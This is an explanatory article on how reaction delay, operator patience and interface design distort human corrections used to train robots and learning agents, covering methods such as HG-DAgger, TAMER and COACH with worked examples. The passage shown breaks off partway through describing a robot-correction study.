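# How delay, fatigue and interface design affect real-time human corrections of learning machines

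## What a real-time correction is and how it becomes training data

A real-time correction is any input a person gives while a machine is acting, in order to change or judge what the machine does. Examples include grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car, nudging a robot arm away from a glass, and pressing a "bad" button when a game-playing program walks into a wall. The person who watches, steers or corrects the machine is called the operator. Engineers keep the operator's inputs because they can also serve as training data. An algorithm called the learner uses the recorded corrections to update the machine's policy, which is the rule the machine uses to choose its next action from what it senses. The policy is now usually a neural network.

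Real-time corrections are appealing as training data because they address mistakes the machine actually makes. But the person giving them needs time to react, has wandering attention, and works through a device with its own delays. The logged corrections reflect all of these factors as well as the person's judgement.

### Four kinds of correction

In a takeover (many papers say "intervention"), the operator takes control from the machine for a while and then hands it back. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot this way in about 15 minutes each. Every 0.2 s, their system stored the state the robot sensed, the action the policy proposed, the person's action if there was one, whether the person had control, and the state that followed. This is the most informative of the four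 records because it shows both what the machine was about to do and what the person did instead.

A physical push leaves the machine running. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, had people shove a robot arm in mid-task and recorded the twisting forces that the shove produced at the arm's joints. Those forces add to the motors' own, so the arm moves under both at once. The push shows a direction of improvement and leaves the destination open. To get further, the learner needs a model of why people push. Losey and colleagues assume that the person scores the robot's behaviour as

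θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

where φ lists features of the task (how upright the cup is, how close it is to the table), θ holds the weight the person gives to each, u is the push, and λ sets the cost of effort. Pushing costs something, so a push is evidence that the robot's current weights are wrong, and the learner shifts its estimate of θ accordingly.

A button press only rates what the learner did. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) uses two values, +1 for good and −1 for bad, on the grounds that people find finer scores hard to give. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues let trainers press several times in a row and summed the presses into a stronger signal. In both cases the learner receives a number and a time, and has to work out which past actions the number refers to, a problem called credit assignment.

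With a continuous rating, the person judges the learner all the time. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to show their approval through the mouse cursor's height in a window, and logged a value at every decision the learner made. The learner adds each value to any reward from the task itself. People don't have to decide when to press a button, but the system keeps recording ratings even when they have stopped moving the mouse.

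### From copying to correcting

Takeovers entered robot training as a way to fix a flaw in imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the expert performs the task, the learner records pairs of situations and actions, and the policy learns to map situations to actions. When the policy makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation the expert never encountered. It has no examples for that situation, so it makes another mistake.

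*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over a task of T steps can be as large as T²ε. The policy has T chances to err, and each error can lead to mistakes on up to T further steps. For example, with one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, a policy that stayed in situations the expert visits would average 0.1 mistakes per run, but the average could reach ten in the worst case.

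Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains a policy on the demonstrations. That policy then runs, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation it gets into. The learner adds these labels to the old data, retrains on all of it, and repeats, so the policy gets examples of the situations its own errors lead to. The guarantee improves to an extra loss of order uTε, where ε is now measured on the situations the learner itself visits, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T, but if a single mistake is unrecoverable, u can itself grow with T and the improvement is lost.

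DAgger requires a human expert to name the right action, moment by moment, for a machine the expert does not fully control. In one version, the person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. In another, a weighted random choice at each step determines whether the car follows the person's command or the policy's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this feels to the person like lag in the controls. People respond to lag by changing how they steer, which degrades the labels.

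HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the operator decide when to intervene. The policy drives until the operator thinks it has entered an unsafe region. The operator then takes over, brings the car back, and returns control. The learner records the operator's actions only during these interventions. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave between. Every method started with 10,000 demonstrated actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger cut collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy held control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag was the cause, though they did not measure it. In a footnote, they restrict HG-DAgger to settings where the expert can quickly spot and react to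 unsafe situations.

Researchers currently use human-gated DAgger to train robots that fold laundry (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*; *DeMaVLA*, 2026) and robots with many-jointed hands (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*).

### The path from error to log

When a gripper that should move in a straight line drifts sideways, eight delays occur between the start of the drift and the entry in the log.

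| Event | Delay before it | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| The error begins | | |
| The error becomes visible | Emergence delay: the error is still too small to see, or its picture is still on the way | System latency, for the picture's share only |
| The operator notices it | Detection delay | Reaction delay |
| The operator judges it worth correcting | Decision delay | Reaction delay |
| The hand starts to move | Motor delay | Reaction delay |
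| The device reads the movement | Input delay: slack, sampling, filtering | System latency |
| The command reaches the robot | Transmission delay | System latency |
| The robot responds | Actuation delay | System latency |
| The log stamps the correction | Logging delay | System latency |

Reaction delay runs from the moment an error can be seen to the moment the person begins to respond. System latency is all the delay the equipment adds, some of which occurs before the person has anything to react to. The last two rows can also come in the opposite order, because some systems log the command and others log the resulting motion.

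Emergence can take the longest. Zhu, Yao and colleagues keep the last 5 s of the robot's states in memory so that the operator can return it to a point before the mistake built up and start the correction there. Decision can take long too. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise a simulated car and found that late takeovers happened unprovoked. Sometimes the supervisor failed to react in time, and sometimes the supervisor saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover. The logging delay is not always trivial either. In a loop that runs every 0.2 s, like the one Peng and colleagues used, a takeover that starts just after one tick has to wait for the next.

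Now put numbers on the gripper. It drifts at 5 cm/s, and the operator objects once it is 2 cm off course. Those 2 cm are the operator's intervention threshold, the amount of error a person tolerates before taking over. Drift below that is no error in the operator's eyes, so the reaction clock starts at 2 cm. The operator needs 0.6 s to react (inside the 0.2 to 0.8 s that MacGlashan and colleagues quote for button feedback) and the equipment adds 0.2 s. In those 0.8 s the gripper covers another 4 cm:

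logged error = threshold + speed × (reaction delay + system latency) = 2 + 5 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 6 cm

A learner that treats the takeover point as the limit of the operator's tolerance infers a limit of 6 cm, three times the true value. If the gripper drifts at 10 cm/s, the same operator, with the same threshold and reflexes, takes over at 10 cm. The learner then infers five times the true value, and the operator also wrongly appears to tolerate larger errors when the robot moves faster.

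Readings at two speeds make it possible to separate the operator's delay from their threshold for correcting. The extra 5 cm/s added 4 cm, so the delay is 0.8 s. Subtracting the 4 cm that this delay contributed to the first reading leaves a threshold of 2 cm. This works only if neither the threshold nor the delay changed with speed. Readings at a single speed are not enough, because a strict operator who reacts slowly and a lenient one who reacts quickly can produce the same log entry.

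Published methods run into this ambiguity. HG-DAgger also computes a safety limit by logging how much the policy's internal copies disagree at each moment of takeover and averaging the last quarter of those readings. If disagreement rises as the car drifts, late takeovers raise the limit, just as they raised 2 cm to 6 cm. Zhu, Meger and Dudek instead model slowness as tolerance. Their simulated expert steps in when the errors in a recent window add up to more than a threshold, and a distracted expert has a higher threshold. In a test on a simulated walking humanoid, with a program as the expert and datasets of equal size, policies trained by HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 from the low-delay data, 3,714 from the average-delay data and 3,343 from the high-delay data. This drop measures the effect of letting errors accumulate, since the experiment did not include human reaction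 time.

The gripper's data show why the drop occurs. The operator's recorded actions begin at 6 cm, so they show how to come back from 6 cm but not what to do at 3 cm. Zhu, Meger and Dudek give the example of a vehicle that veers off its path until its supervisor steps in just before it hits a tree. The policy learns to avoid trees but may never learn to stay on the path.

So far every delay has been exactly 0.8 s, but real delays vary. Timing bias is the average amount by which corrections are late, and timing noise is the variation around that average. Suppose the gripper operator's total delay averages 0.8 s with a standard deviation of 0.3 s. At 5 cm/s, the logged errors scatter around 6 cm with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. Averaging a hundred takeovers shrinks the uncertainty to 0.15 cm, but the average stays around 6 cm because more data reduces only the effect of the noise, not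 the bias.

For button presses, noise in the delay is harder to correct than bias. Shifting every press back by 0.8 s corrects the bias, but any single press may still be matched to the wrong action. The wheeled robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 ms, so an error of 0.3 s misplaces a press by about nine decisions. Zhang and colleagues apply the same constant delay to everyone, which assumes bias without noise. *DQN-TAMER* treats the delay as random because it depends on the person's concentration and the complexity of the scene, and reports that human feedback could harm existing learning algorithms that treated it as immediate.

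### What the simplest learner assumes

Training a learner on the correction log without adjustment assumes that the person corrects promptly, skillfully and consistently over time. It also assumes that the person corrects everything they disapprove of, so that no correction means approval, and that the log records what they meant.

*Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, states the first two assumptions explicitly. In its model, the person considers some region of situations and actions good enough, leaves the robot alone inside it, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves. The learner therefore labels the last stretch before a takeover "bad" and everything earlier "good". If that stretch covers half a second, the learner labels the drifting gripper's path from 3.5 to 6 cm "bad" and its path from 2 to 3.5 cm "good", even though the operator already disliked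 the earlier part. Failures of completeness are harder to detect, because an operator who was looking out of the window leaves the same record as one who was content.

A recorded correction may not match what the person intended when their body or the device adds unintended movement. Losey and colleagues found that people who push a many-jointed robot arm to correct one aspect of its motion accidentally disturb others, and that a learner that treats the whole push as intended learns things nobody meant to teach. A similar problem can occur in takeovers. If the operator's gloved hand and the robot's hand are in different poses at the switch, the first recorded movements may only be the operator lining the two up. Zhu, Yao and colleagues have the operator match poses beforehand, then blend the robot's hand from its last command to the operator's over 2 s. During the blend, they log the operator's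 live command, which differs from what the robot executes.

Zhang and colleagues train a model to stand in for the human rater, assuming that a person always gives the same rating to the same action in the same situation, although they note that people's criteria often change during training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether ratings stay the same by asking online participants to train a virtual dog using a scale from −50 to 50. All participants eventually rated the same mediocre first step. On average, people who had just watched the dog behave badly gave it 9.8, those who had watched mediocre behaviour gave it −18.3, and those who had watched good behaviour gave it −10.8. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also cites several studies in which people gave less feedback as training went on. They may have been tired, or the learner may have improved and needed less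 comment, and it is not possible to tell which from the amount of feedback alone.

The assumption that builders make most openly is that the person correcting the machine is skilled. Peng and colleagues treat human actions as optimal. Amin and colleagues label each action in their data by whether it did better than expected, but they label every human correction positive without doing the calculation. They call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrective actions. Later in the paper they concede that even expert operators cannot guarantee interventions of consistent quality, so some clumsy corrections enter the training data labeled as good.

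## Reaction time and matching feedback to the action it judges

The gripper operator in the worked example took 0.6 s to react. Whether that is fast depends on what the response involves. A healthy adult takes roughly 0.2 s to press a key when a light comes on. Psychologists call this simple reaction time, because there is one signal and one response. Choice reaction time is longer, because the person also has to work out which of several responses to give. Judging whether a moving robot is doing well takes longer still, and often the robot's behaviour gets gradually worse without any signal.

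### How long a response takes

In 1952 the British psychologist William Edmund Hick described how choice reaction time grows with the number of alternatives. Hick's law is usually written

RT = a + b · log₂ n

where n is the number of equally likely alternatives, a is the time the response takes when there is nothing to choose, and b is the time that each doubling of the alternatives adds. With round textbook values of 0.2 s for a and 0.15 s for b, choosing between two responses takes 0.35 s, between four 0.5 s and between eight 0.65 s. Hick's own version had n + 1 in place of n, to count the possibility that no signal comes. For someone supervising a robot, that possibility is the normal state of affairs.

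When some responses are more likely than others, the law uses a measure of information instead of the logarithm of n, and an unlikely response carries more information. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the law by modelling reaction time as a baseline plus a multiple of the distance between the actions that suit the present situation and the actor's usual mix of actions. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For an operator who is certain that a correction is needed now, the distance is 1 bit if they usually correct half the time. If they correct one time in a hundred, it is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and at 0.15 s per bit the correction comes about 0.8 s later. Under this model, an operator would slow down as the learner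 improves and needs fewer corrections. But Wu and Sims ran the model only on simulated grid worlds, with time constants they chose arbitrarily, so the 0.8 s should not be used as a design value for a robot.

Recordings of brain activity show roughly how soon a person registers an error. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, review experiments with scalp electrodes in which the voltage dips between 80 and 300 ms after a person makes or sees a mistake and peaks between 200 and 500 ms after it. Some researchers want to send these signals directly to the learner, which would remove the delay of moving a hand. But the signal is weak: Poole and Lee's clean curve, with a dip at about 250 ms and a peak at about 350 ms, is an average over 185 trials from one person.

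In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) measured a full response. Thirteen people watched a simulated humanoid robot bend and straighten its right elbow. They wore a forearm band that picked up muscle activity, and had to flex the wrist when the elbow bent and relax it when the elbow straightened. With the other hand, they could press keys to reward or punish a learner that controlled the robot's left elbow and was meant to match the right one.

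Each time the right arm changed position, the muscle signal stayed wrong for about 20 time steps. Mathewson and Pilarski convert this to 660 ms, although they also give the step length as 30 ms, which would make it 600 ms. This delay is the time people took to follow a movement, not to judge one, and it includes any lag the system added by averaging the muscle signal over time.

### Dividing a press among recent actions

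A robot that decides every 0.2 s makes about three decisions in those 600 ms. When a press arrives, the learner has to guess which of them the person meant. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in the late 2000s, divides the press among all the candidates. It starts from a probability density f over delays. The area under f between two delays is the probability that the person is responding to something that happened that long ago. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure:

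1. A press arrives, worth +1 or −1. For each past time step, the learner works out how long ago the step ended (x seconds) and how long ago it began (y seconds).
2. The step's credit is the area under the density between those delays, ∫ f(u) du from x to y.
3. The learner multiplies the value of the press by the credit and adds the result to the step's label, h. If the person presses several times, the shares add up.
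4. Each labelled step becomes a training example. The learner predicts the person's reward as w · φ, where φ lists features of the situation and action and w holds their weights. It then corrects the weights by α(h − w · φ)φ, where α sets the size of the correction.

The learner then chooses whichever action has the highest predicted reward. It doesn't plan ahead, on the theory that the person has already taken the consequences into account.

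Here is the arithmetic for a gamma density with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28 s, a lopsided curve that rises from zero to a peak at 0.28 s and then falls slowly, with a mean of 0.56 s. The area under it up to a delay of u seconds is

F(u) = 1 − (1 + u/0.28) · e^(−u/0.28)

Suppose the person presses just as a 0.2 s step ends. That step gets F(0.2) = 0.16. The one before it gets F(0.4) − F(0.2) = 0.42 − 0.16 = 0.26, and so on. The last column shows how COACH, a method described below, would treat the same press.

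| When the step took place | TAMER credit | COACH weight (shift of 2 steps, λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 s before the press | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 s | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 s | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 s | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 s | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Earlier | 0.13 in total | 0.25 in total |

A second press 0.2 s later moves everything down a row, so the step that had 0.16 gains 0.26 and its label becomes 0.42.

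Dividing the press this way does no harm while the robot keeps doing the same thing, because all the steps that share the credit deserve it. It causes errors when the robot changes what it is doing. Suppose the robot reaches the wrong way, starts to recover, and 0.4 s into the recovery the person presses "bad" for the original mistake. The recovery then gets 42% of the blame. Other presses will correct the label if the robot makes this mistake in many different circumstances, but if the same recovery always follows the same mistake, the learner will keep punishing the recovery.

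The result also depends on using the right density. Li and colleagues trace the idea to research on visual search, in which people look for a target and report whether it is there, a different task from evaluating a robot.

Even so, rough matching can be good enough to learn from. Li and colleagues had TAMER play a version of the video game Super Mario, and the first author trained it by pressing two keys. After 12 games it scored 120 points. A standard learning algorithm without a human trainer needed about 500 games to reach that score. More elaborate software reached 149 points, close to the best possible, after 300 games. Much of TAMER's speed must come from the trainer's knowledge of the game, and the comparison doesn't measure how much better TAMER would do if it knew exactly which action each press was for.

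COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed, handles delay more simply. It assigns each press to the action the robot took d steps earlier, and picks d to cover a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 s. On their robot, which decided every 33 ms, that range runs from about 6 to 24 steps. Actions before that one get a smaller share through an eligibility trace, a running record of recent decisions that fades with time:

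e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s)

Here a and s are the action and situation from d steps ago, π is the probability that the policy chooses that action, and ∇ log π is the change to the policy's parameters that would make the action more likely. At each step the old trace shrinks by the factor λ, a number between 0 and 1. The learner then changes its parameters by αfe, where f is now the value of the feedback. COACH keeps several traces that fade at different rates, so a trainer can comment on either the last moment or a longer stretch.

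COACH also interprets a press differently from TAMER, which treats it as a fixed judgment of an action. MacGlashan and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average behavior. As the policy adopts a good action, that action's advantage shrinks to zero, so a satisfied trainer can stop pressing without the learner forgetting anything.

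If real delays followed the gamma density above, no fixed shift would work very well on its own. The most likely 0.2 s step would contain the right action only 26% of the time, and the most likely 33 ms step only about 4%. The trace partly compensates, but only for delays longer than d steps, because more recent actions never get credit. With the settings in the table, the 42% of presses that came within 0.4 s of the event would be credited entirely to actions before the one the person meant. A builder who is unsure of the delay would do better to set d for the fastest responses and let a slowly fading trace cover the others, although this blurs the feedback.

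Deep TAMER (2018) replaced TAMER's weighted sum of features with a deep neural network. According to *DQN-TAMER*, Deep TAMER uses the full value of a press as the training target for every recent action, whereas TAMER gives each action a share. Deep TAMER also stores these labelled actions and trains on them repeatedly. This makes more use of each press, but it also repeats the error when a press is assigned to the wrong action.

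### What a delay of one step can do

*DQN-TAMER* used programs as observers to test how much delay matters, since a program's delay can be set exactly. In one task, the learner had to navigate a maze on an 8 × 8 grid. The observer gave +1 when a move brought the learner closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. Its feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The learners that allowed for delay weren't given these figures and assumed all three delays were equally likely.

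The simplest way to use the feedback is to add it to the task's own reward as if it were immediate. Without delay, a learner that did this outperformed one that had no human help. When the feedback arrived an average of 0.8 of a step late, the two performed about the same. This is plausible in a maze, where consecutive moves often go in different directions and praise for one move is credited to the next. The paper warns that feedback can harm learners that ignore delay, but this result shows only a loss of the benefit.

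Less frequent feedback slowed every method, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly because it learns only from human feedback. The paper's own method keeps two estimates, one of the task's long-term reward and one of the human's feedback, and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum. The weight on the human estimate is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step, so it halves roughly every 7,000 steps. This combined method performed best with sparse feedback. When the observer quit after 30 rounds, it kept improving, while Deep TAMER stopped.

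These results support allowing for delay, but they provide little evidence about the effect of assuming the wrong delay. The assumed delays covered the same three steps as the true ones and averaged 1 step, compared with a true average of 0.8. No observer took longer to respond than the maximum delay the learner allowed for.

Since then, several systems have reduced the need to match feedback to actions. GUIDE, the mouse-cursor system from 2024, collects a rating at every decision and shifts all the ratings back in time by one constant delay. The takeover systems of 2025 and 2026 require no matching, because the log pairs the person's own action with the situation in which they took it. A late takeover still leaves the early part of the mistake uncorrected.

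Designers can also slow the task down. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) had 14 people teach a character on a grid by saying "yes" or "no". A second participant, who didn't know the task, secretly steered the character according to what they heard. The character moved once every 1.25 s, a pace that pilot tests had shown to be neither too dull nor too hard. Under the gamma density above, 94% of responses come within 1.25 s, so there would rarely be more than one or two moves that the feedback could refer to. Knierim and colleagues later trained TAMER on four of the recorded sessions. A robot arm that has to correct its movement before it knocks something over can't wait 1.25 s between decisions.

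### Raters who run seconds behind

GUIDE's cursor resembles a tool that emotion researchers have used for years. An annotator watches or listens to a recording and moves a cursor to show how the speaker seems to feel from moment to moment, usually on scales of arousal (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive). The cursor can lag more than three seconds behind the emotion, according to *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (Sethu, Mower Provost and colleagues, 2019). That is several times the delay that TAMER and COACH allow for. The annotator has to see or hear enough to form an impression, decide how far it has changed and then move the cursor, and moods rarely begin at a definite moment.

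Nobody knows the true emotion at each instant, so researchers have to infer the lag from how well the ratings line up with the recording. Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, describe the methods in use. One is to slide the ratings back by different amounts and calculate, for each, the mutual information between the ratings and measurable features of the recording:

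I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where x runs over the values of the features and y over the ratings. The sum is zero when the features tell you nothing about the rating, and grows as they tell you more. The shift with the highest value is the estimated lag. Mariooryad and Busso, who introduced this approach, improved the accuracy of an emotion recogniser by 7% in relative terms.

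Another approach is to try a range of constant shifts, train a recogniser on each, and keep the shift that gives the best predictions. Khorram and colleagues did this with two public collections of recorded conversations, one in French and one in German, with six annotators each. They tried shifts from 0 to 6 s in steps of 0.4 s. Arousal predictions improved up to a shift of 2.4 s, while valence predictions improved up to 2 s and then stayed level until 3.2 s. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that shifts of 4 s for arousal and 2 s for valence worked best.

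The best shift therefore depends on the recordings, the annotators and the recogniser. The recogniser that Khorram and colleagues used for this test processed 2 s of sound at a time, so it could compensate for some misalignment. This may partly explain why the valence results were so flat.

The third method learns the lag together with the prediction. Khorram and colleagues added a layer to their neural network that delays its output by τ seconds, and training adjusted τ from a random starting value between 0 and 20 s. Depending on the data and the scale, 45% to 80% of runs settled between 1.5 and 3.5 s, in line with the search over constant shifts. The method needs far less computing than that search, but it isn't fully dependable because the other runs got stuck outside that range.

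The more complicated methods often gain very little. Vargas-Quiros, Cabrera-Quiros and colleagues (2022) note in *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* that Mariooryad and Busso found a constant shift to be as good as their own mutual-information method in most cases.

The likely reason is that emotion ratings change slowly. When Khorram and colleagues removed all variation faster than once every 2 s, the ratings barely changed. Suppose a rating follows a smooth wave that repeats every 10 s, and that it is still misaligned by 0.3 s after the constant shift. The correlation between the true and misaligned waves is cos(2π × 0.3/10), or 0.98, so the remaining error hardly matters. For a wave that repeats every 2 s, the same error lowers the correlation to 0.59.

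Shifting all feedback by a constant amount leaves some timing error. This error matters little for a slowly changing signal, such as a rating of a robot's performance over a minute, but it is still a problem for a learner that has to match a button press to a single decision.

### Measuring delay with events of known timing

A laugh is short enough for an annotator's reaction delay to matter. In the recordings that Vargas-Quiros and colleagues used, the average laugh lasted 1.14 s. If an annotator presses a key half a second after such a laugh starts and releases it half a second after the laugh ends, the marked interval and the actual laugh overlap for 0.64 s out of a combined 1.64 s, or 39%. The researchers also suspected that the delay depends on the task, so they measured it instead of using a figure from earlier work.

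The researchers recruited 48 people online to annotate clips, each about 7 s long, from a networking event in the Netherlands. The annotators held down a key for as long as they thought a particular person was laughing. Each annotated up to 84 clips, a third with sound only, a third with picture only and a third with both, and never saw the same clip twice. Six of the clips, two in each format, were the same for everyone. The researchers had marked the start and end of the laughter in these six by hand, using software for precise labelling. They calculated each annotator's average delay by comparing these times with the annotator's key presses, then subtracted it from all of that annotator's labels.

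This is a direct measurement, and it allows for people who are consistently slow. But it averages only six clips into a single number, so it can't show whether someone takes longer to recognise laughter without sound or slows down during the 45-minute session.

In a further test, the same annotators pressed a key whenever a circle appeared on the screen, which is close to a simple reaction-time task. Their responses started and stopped much more in unison for the circle than for laughter. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues conclude that the annotators disagreed about when a laugh begins, beyond any difference in reflexes. They disagreed even more about when it ends, since laughter tends to fade into speech. Subtracting each person's reaction delay can't remove this disagreement, because the annotators are timing different events.

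Annotators also missed more laughs when they had no sound. The researchers built a reference set by majority vote from annotations made with both sound and picture. People with sound only found 94% of the laughs in that set. People with picture only found 70%, and the laughs they missed were mostly quieter ones. Pairs of annotators also agreed less without sound. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.82 with sound only and 0.55 with picture only.

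People labelling silent video missed some laughs, but models that detected laughter from video performed about as well with their labels as with labels made with sound. The researchers suggest that faint laughs would have been hard for such a model to learn from anyway. Models that detected laughter from sound did better with labels made with sound. An operator who supervises a robot through a silent camera may likewise miss errors that people would hear before seeing, such as a slipping gear.

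The calibration method would also work for robots. A program could insert a few staged errors at recorded times and measure how long each operator takes to respond. The errors would have to be abrupt, because with a slow drift the measured time would also include the time the error took to grow large enough for the operator to intervene.

### When one delay per person is not enough

Calibration corrects for differences between people, but not for the same person responding to some events faster than to others. Khorram and colleagues found signs of that variation. They built a network that sorts moments of speech into overlapping groups by how they sound and learns a separate delay for each group. It needed at least 8 groups to predict arousal well and 16 for valence.

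Part of this gain may be unrelated to timing, because each extra group also gives the network another set of predictions to combine. Across all the German recordings, the network's predictions kept improving as it was allowed longer delays, up to 7.5 s. During laughter, however, allowing delays of more than 2.5 s for arousal or 1.5 s for valence made the predictions considerably worse. Khorram and colleagues infer that annotators recognise emotion sooner in a laugh than in ordinary speech. If something similar holds for robots, operators will respond faster to a crash than to clumsiness, and a constant delay will not fit both.

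People also hold back feedback on purpose. In the experiment with the humanoid's elbow, participants gave noticeably less feedback while the arm was moving and waited for it to settle. A learner with a delay density centred on half a second would credit the resulting presses to the arm's resting position, even if the person was judging the movement. Mathewson and Pilarski spread each press over the steps that followed it, reasoning that those steps were probably nearly as good. This is reasonable when the arm stays still for several seconds, and it is the opposite of what TAMER does. Operators who can take over the controls also wait to see whether the machine will recover.

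People sometimes give feedback before the event it judges. Knierim and colleagues recorded one person playing three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no" as feedback for a learner. The player sometimes reacted to what had just happened and sometimes anticipated what was about to happen. They therefore matched each word to everything from half a second before it began to half a second after it ended, a window of about 1.7 s.

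This was a single person, who was playing the game and knew what they intended to do next. Someone watching a robot knows less about what it will do next, but a robot that repeats a task many times becomes predictable. An operator who has seen it drop the same cup twice may well press "bad" as it reaches for the cup a third time. Neither TAMER's density nor COACH's shift allows for feedback that comes before the action it judges, so both would apply the feedback to whatever the robot did before it reached. A learner could extend the density to cover the moments after a press, but it would then have to wait for those moments to pass before learning from the press.

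## When people take over, and what it means when they do not

Most corrections come late, and reaction delay is only part of the reason. An operator may notice an error but wait to see whether the machine recovers, or may think the error too small to correct. A learner should treat the moments before a takeover differently depending on the reason for the delay. It must also interpret the much longer stretches in which the operator does nothing.

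### Slow, patient and tolerant operators

Suppose three people supervise the gripper that drifts sideways at 5 cm/s, and all take over when it is 6 cm off course. The slow operator objects to any error above 2 cm but takes 0.8 s to act, including equipment delay. The patient operator has the same standard and could act in 0.4 s, but waits another 0.4 s to see whether the gripper corrects itself. The tolerant operator also acts in 0.4 s, but accepts errors of up to 4 cm.

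| Operator | Intervention threshold | Unavoidable delay | Deliberate wait | Takeover at 5 cm/s | Takeover at 10 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 cm | 0.8 s | none | 6 cm | 10 cm |
| Patient | 2 cm | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 6 cm | 10 cm |
| Tolerant | 4 cm | 0.4 s | none | 6 cm | 8 cm |

At 5 cm/s the three operators' log entries are identical. Comparing takeovers at two speeds, as in the earlier worked example, shows which operator is tolerant. But it doesn't show which of the other two is slow and which is patient, because the error grows as much during a deliberate wait as during a slow reaction.

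Cases where the gripper recovers on its own would distinguish a patient operator from a slow one. If the gripper turns back during the wait, the patient operator leaves it alone, while the slow operator may already have started to move and take over unnecessarily. But the log has no entry when the gripper recovers without a takeover, so it omits the cases that would show patience.

The difference affects how a learner should label the path before the takeover. The slow operator considered everything beyond 2 cm a mistake, while the tolerant one considered the path from 2 to 4 cm fine. The patient operator was undecided about that stretch and would have been satisfied if the gripper had turned back.

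In a study by Zhu and colleagues, supervisors of a simulated car both reacted late and waited on purpose. The researchers get the missing information by asking supervisors, after a takeover or once all the data are in, how much error they had been willing to accept. They don't expect a precise number, but they assume that people know in hindsight roughly how late they were. That seems reasonable for a deliberate wait, but someone who was looking elsewhere when the error began can't easily say how long it lasted.

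The answers also change what a learner can infer when a supervisor doesn't interrupt. If a strict supervisor left one stretch of driving alone and a lenient supervisor interrupted another, the interrupted stretch must have been worse. If the strict supervisor interrupted and the lenient one didn't, we can't tell which stretch was worse, because the lenient supervisor may have tolerated worse driving. The learner that Zhu and colleagues propose therefore compares two stretches only when the supervisor who interrupted was at least as lenient as the one who didn't.

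How long people wait before stepping in depends partly on how well they know the machine. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and eventually get stuck in each one. The robot's behaviour was prerecorded, so everyone saw the same thing until they stepped in. They could do this once per tunnel, by placing a waypoint on the map. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot longer to recover. Novices gave reasons such as the robot being stuck near a wall.

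There is no reason to expect experience to slow anyone's reflexes, so this is fairly good evidence that the experienced users chose to wait. But the study had only five of them, and the statistical test treats each person's four takeovers as if they came from four different people. The rule of one intervention per tunnel may also have encouraged people to save it. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for anyone who collects corrections, because the most skilled operators, whose actions are the most worth copying, would also let an error run longest before acting.

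### People correct a good robot sooner

Zhu and colleagues raise the target threshold during data collection as the policy improves, on the theory that people come to trust the policy to recover from small mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, started from much the same theory and found the reverse.

Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. They could grab the arm and guide it at any time. Left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of the trials for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. When it was going to fail, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour half the time and for a spot outside the holes otherwise. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would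 earn them extra money. In fact it followed fixed plans, so it never got better or worse, and everyone received the full payment.

The researchers also varied how easy the motion was to read. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path so that an observer could tell early where the arm was going. Illegible motion first headed towards places that were not its destination. Each combination of competence and motion had ten participants.

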